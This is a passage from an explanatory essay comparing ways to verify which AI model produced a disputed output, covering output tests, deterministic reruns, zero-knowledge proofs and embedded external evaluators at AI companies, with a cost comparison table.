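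Exact agreement may not be necessary. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a check that tests only whether an approved computation predicts the recorded output well. When the seed is known, usually only one next token is plausible, so repeated mismatches in a long answer are suspicious even if an occasional one is not. The provider and inspectors have to agree how many mismatches count as a fault and how many as cheating. If they allow too many, a provider could hide small substitutions among the errors.

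Providers won't hand their weights to a customer's expert, so the same proposal offers three ways to keep them secret. The provider can repeat the computation inside an enclosure the inspectors control, or the inspectors can repeat it inside one the provider controls. The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that doesn't reveal the weights.

A rerun is also weak evidence when the disputed output is short. If the output was the single word "approve", several versions of the model would probably give the same word. The version is much easier to identify from a long answer with visible reasoning.

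Second, a successful rerun shows that this model gives this output for this input, but not that it did so at 14:02 on Tuesday. A dishonest provider could search afterwards for an input that makes the approved model produce the disputed order, then present it as the original. Ruling this out requires that someone outside the company received a hash of the real input and output at the time.

### Proving the calculation

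Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use matches the description. A zero-knowledge proof can supply one. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. The provider can later produce a proof that the committed model, given a certain input, produces a certain output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and forging one is practically impossible.

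Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the calculation the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply related shortcuts to every step of the model and also hide the numbers.

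Producing the proof is the slow part. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters that took under 15 minutes to produce. Two years later, the largest models in published systems were still about that size, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

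At 15 minutes each, proofs for a million answers a day would require more than 10,000 machines running around the clock. But a court might need only one proof, and the provider can produce it after the dispute begins if it has kept the input and the weights. For a model of that size, 15 minutes of computing would be a trivial expense in a lawsuit. A late proof still has the same weakness as a late rerun, so it needs the same hash recorded on the day of the action.

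The proof also covers only a close copy of the model that answered, because these systems use a form of whole-number arithmetic while AI chips use rounded decimals. The copy could choose a different token when two are almost equally likely. A provider could avoid this mismatch by running the whole-number version for customers, if it were fast enough.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, presents zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative for people who do not want to trust a chip's designer and manufacturer. Avoiding that trust is the proofs' main advantage over attestation, and it would matter most between rival governments. In a £40,000 dispute, a court would probably accept the chip maker's attestation long before anyone could produce a zero-knowledge proof for an answer from a leading model.

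### Evaluators inside the company

A company can also let independent people see its systems and records. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the evaluation organisation METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

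In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delayed report could still help a court, but it might not if the model version were redacted. A company would find it hard to justify redacting a hash of the weights, because the hash reveals nothing about them.

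People with this kind of access can investigate questions that the model's answers alone can't settle. Camargo notes that privileged access may expose hidden rules that alter a model's output. An evaluator could also send a test request, see which server handled it and check whether the log recorded the right version.

Preparing material for outsiders may also improve a company's records, since Anthropic noticed the gap in its search for security incidents only while doing this for METR.

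Six people can test whether the logging works, but they cannot follow millions of requests and so cannot vouch for every entry. They also depend on what the company has kept. If it deleted the transcript of the wholesaler's session after 30 days, an evaluator who arrived in the third month could not read it. Both arrangements are voluntary, whereas a truck inspector has a legal right to see a tachograph. Neither company set up its programme to settle disputes with customers, and the wholesaler has no right to send an evaluator to look for its payment.

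### How the four methods compare

| | What someone must store | Who must cooperate | Cost | Value months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Dated answers from the service, and usually from a trusted copy | Nobody at the service | Often under $1 per audit | Shows how the service generally behaved on the days of the tests |
| Running the request again | Full input, settings, seed, weights and software | The provider | Low for one rerun; repeatable arithmetic made one 2025 test about 60% slower | Strong for a long answer, if an outsider has held its hash since that day |
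| Zero-knowledge proof | Full input, weights and an earlier commitment to them | The provider | Up to 15 minutes of computing per proof at 13 billion parameters | Strong for small models, under the same condition |
| Evaluators on site | The logs and transcripts they need to inspect | The provider, for as long as they work there | Specialists' time | Depends on what the company kept and what they may publish |

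For the wholesaler, a rerun is the most realistic of the four methods. It can use the model that actually answers customers, however large, and it addresses the one payment in dispute. Storing old weights should not be a serious problem, since twenty versions of a 500-gigabyte model take up ten terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The provider also has to keep the text of the request, which reduces privacy.

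None of these methods would show whether an employee approved the £40,000 payment. The evidence for that is probably in the wholesaler's own systems, and the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI examine the AI companies, not their customers.
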